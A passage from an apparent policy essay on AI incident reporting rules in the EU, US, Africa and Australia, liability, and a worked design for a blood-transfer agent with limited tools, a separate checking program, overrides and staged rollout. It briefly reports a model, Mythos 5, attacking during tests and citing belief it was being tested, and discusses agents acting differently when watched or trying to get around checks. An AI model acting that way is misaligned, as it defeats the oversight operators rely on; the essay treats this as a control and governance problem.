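The European Union's rules on reporting AI incidents are confusing. The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents. According to the training company AI CERTs, draft guidance gives them two days to report a widespread breach of the rules or harm to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious cases. Under a 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, some of these reports go directly to the EU's AI Office.

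The same amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The reporting article is in a different chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But the postponed rules include the ones that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that it has nothing to report yet, and the regulator could reasonably disagree.

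Companies can keep selling a type of AI system without meeting the high-risk rules if it was lawfully on the market before the deadline and they don't significantly change its design, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. This exemption may not last long for an agent, because AI suppliers update their products so often.

National Law Review notes that the EU did not delay its separate duties on general-purpose models, which include reporting by developers of the largest ones. A developer like OpenAI therefore already has reporting duties in Europe that a smaller company selling a blood allocation system may not have. The AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in aircraft to aviation law, so a drone crash caused by faulty AI would normally go to the aviation authority.

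In the United States, California and New York have passed reporting laws for advanced AI models. The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, so a company should check that both laws are still in force. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare breach, which apparently hurt nobody, might not have had to be reported.

It is unclear whether any African country specifically requires reports of AI incidents. Kenya and Nigeria require organisations to report serious leaks of personal data within 72 hours, and Rwanda requires it within 48. These laws would apply if an agent exposed patients' names, but not if it sent the last bag of O-negative blood to the wrong town.

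Australia does not yet require AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents, but it plans a new regulator that could penalise those that don't "rapidly" tell the government about them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, but these only call for officials to consider reporting deadlines and include no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting.

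A reporting deadline alone would not have fixed the Medicare delay, because such deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI had documented the breach 54 days after it happened and sent its email 29 days later. A 15-day limit could have brought the email forward by two weeks, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days. People usually notice a crashed drone, but a break-in by software may leave no visible trace, so reporting rules also have to require companies to look for incidents.

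The rule should also apply to any action outside an agent's authorised limits, whether or not it caused harm. This would be the equivalent of a loss of control under SORA. It would produce more reports, but many would be short, and they would reveal a dangerous pattern of behaviour before it caused a death.

### Liability and staged expansion

Several organizations may share responsibility for one AI agent. One develops the model, another builds a product around it, and a hospital or ministry decides what to use it for. If the agent fails, each can blame the others. Naming one operator in the contract works as well for an agent as it does for autonomous delivery, because it settles whom to claim from before anyone knows what caused the failure.

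Criminal law is less ready. The Australian review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose AI model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Information Age reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. A new offence might make companies more careful, but a hospital seeking money to replace spoiled blood would still need a contract or a civil claim.

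Staged expansion worked for drones because the first routes resembled the later ones. An AI agent may face situations in its second year that never arose in the first, and its supplier may have replaced the model by then.

The agent may also behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5 often gave this as a reason for attacking, so a trial could make an agent look worse than it would be in service. Another agent might be more careful when it suspects that somebody is watching. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed the situation was simulated. This is sensible for a ministry too, since it can't know what the model will believe in service.

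### An agent that moves blood between ten hospitals

Suppose a national blood service wants an agent to move blood between ten hospitals. Each morning the agent reads their stock levels, forecasts demand and orders transfers by drone or van. It would act several times a day, whereas the allocation software in Sierra Leone makes recommendations once a quarter for people to approve.

**Limits.** The agent gets one tool, a form for ordering a transfer. It can choose the sending hospital, the receiving hospital, one of eight blood types and up to six units. That allows:

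10 × 9 × 8 × 6 = 4,320 possible orders

The agent handles only red blood cells, which keep for weeks, and not platelets, which last only days. It cannot buy or discard blood, send emails or change its own permissions. Engineers can write rules that cover every action it can take, which they could never do for an agent with a web browser.

A separate program checks every order and holds the password for the dispatch system. It blocks any transfer that would leave a hospital below its reserve, say four units of O-negative, and doesn't count blood that is still on the road. It allows no more than four transfers an hour and 20 a day. If the counts from hospital refrigerators were right, the agent's transfers could not take a hospital below its reserve, however badly the agent reasoned. Staff would have to count the blood by hand regularly to catch wrong counts.

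Each Monday, a manager at the blood service approves a plan that sets target stocks and routine transfers for every hospital. If the agent fails or tries to exceed its limits, it places no new orders and the service falls back on the last approved plan. Vehicles already on the road finish their trips, because blood left in a van would spoil. The plan has to pass the same checks as the agent's orders, since by Friday it may call for blood that a hospital no longer has. After seven days without a new plan, staff allocate blood by telephone.

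The reserve also makes it safer to stop partway through a series of transfers. Suppose hospital B has eight units of O-negative, and the agent plans for B to send six to hospital C and receive six from hospital A. If B sends first and the agent then stops, B is left with two. The checking program would reject that sequence because two is below the reserve of four. B has to wait for A's blood, which raises its stock to 14, and can then send six and keep eight. The service can stop after any step without leaving B below its reserve, though C has to wait longer.

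The duty officer at the blood service can stop the agent by cancelling its access to the order form, which works even if the agent ignores instructions. A laboratory manager at any of the ten hospitals can refuse to release that hospital's blood, and the ministry can suspend the whole service. Each order waits ten minutes before dispatch so the duty officer can review it. If each review takes two minutes, four orders an hour take eight minutes of the officer's time. Doctors' emergency requests go straight to the duty officer, so bleeding patients don't have to wait for the agent.

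The checking program keeps a log of the stock figures the agent received, every order (including refused ones), the model version, and any change a person made. The receiving hospital confirms when the blood arrived and whether it was usable. The agent can add a reason for each order but can't edit the log. The blood service stores a copy that the supplier can't change.

Every night, the service also calculates where the blood would have been under the last approved plan. If a patient died at a hospital that had no blood, and the approved plan would have left five units there, the family would have much better evidence than most victims of a late drone delivery. The family would still have to show that the blood would probably have saved the patient.

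**Notification.** Both hospitals receive a message about every transfer, and the duty officer receives one about every refused order. The ministry and the supplier must be told within 24 hours if the agent tries to get around the checks or alter its monitoring, or if a hospital runs out of blood after one of the agent's transfers. The supplier must also warn its other customers, because their copies of the model may have the same fault. Every message goes to a named person with a deputy, so that it does not go unread.

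The blood service is the named operator. It pays for spoiled blood and wasted trips within 14 days, regardless of fault, and recovers the money from the supplier if the software caused the loss. If an order that breaks the limits gets through, the service also pays for any resulting harm, and claimants don't have to prove fault. If an order within the limits leads to harm, a claimant would have to prove that the service was careless, because paying without such proof might lead the service to hoard blood at every hospital to avoid claims.

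The service should expand in stages. For the first three months, the agent could only recommend transfers. Suppose it recommends 20 a day for 90 days and staff find no dangerous ones among the 1,800. By the statistical rule used for drone flights, the true rate could still be as high as:

3/1,800 = 1 in 600

At 20 transfers a day, that would be one dangerous order a month. The service could then let the agent place orders for two hospitals with the checks in place, and add more hospitals if the agent's record stays good. Whenever the supplier changes the model, the agent should go back to only recommending orders.

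With limits this tight, ordinary software could handle most of the tasks. An agent would be worth having mainly if it could use information that doesn't fit in a spreadsheet, such as a message that a bridge has flooded or a refrigerator has broken. But a false message could cause the agent to send blood to the wrong place. The blood service should first compare the agent with simpler software on the same past data, and choose the simpler software if the results are close.

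### What a ministry could check for itself

Relying on an outside AI company is difficult even for rich institutions. Australia's financial regulator reviewed banks, insurers and retirement funds in late 2025 and found that they relied too heavily on outside AI suppliers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026). A health ministry in a low-resource country will usually have fewer engineers and less bargaining power.

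In the blood example, the ministry could still check a lot without the supplier's help. Its staff could count the blood, telephone hospitals to confirm deliveries, and compare shortages with those under the old plan. They could also submit forbidden orders to the checking program and check that it refuses them all. The program would be short enough for a local software engineer to read in full. The ministry could test the override by using it once a month, and it should disconnect the supplier for a day to check that the last approved plan runs without it.

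The ministry could not verify how the supplier trained the model, whether the agent would behave differently in a crisis, or whether its stated reasons were the real ones. It also couldn't see incidents involving other customers. If the model ran on computers abroad, the ministry couldn't be certain it was the same model as last week. Rerunning 200 saved cases every week and comparing the answers would reveal some changes, but the supplier could alter the model in ways those cases missed.

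A health ministry could use a model that it can download and run on its own computers. A standard digital fingerprint would then show whether anyone had changed the model's files, and the supplier couldn't switch the model off from abroad. The ministry would have to pay for the computers and find people to maintain them, and it still wouldn't know how the model would behave in a new situation.

Health ministries buying AI agents could copy some contract terms from European law. Under the AI Act as amended, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. The AI Office can order a company to explain its systems and keep its records, and can send in independent experts, according to EUR-Lex. A company that ignores certain orders can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. A ministry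 in Ghana or Rwanda can't use these powers, but it can ask for the same access, explanations and records in its contract. It should ask before its hospitals depend on the agent, while it can still choose another supplier.
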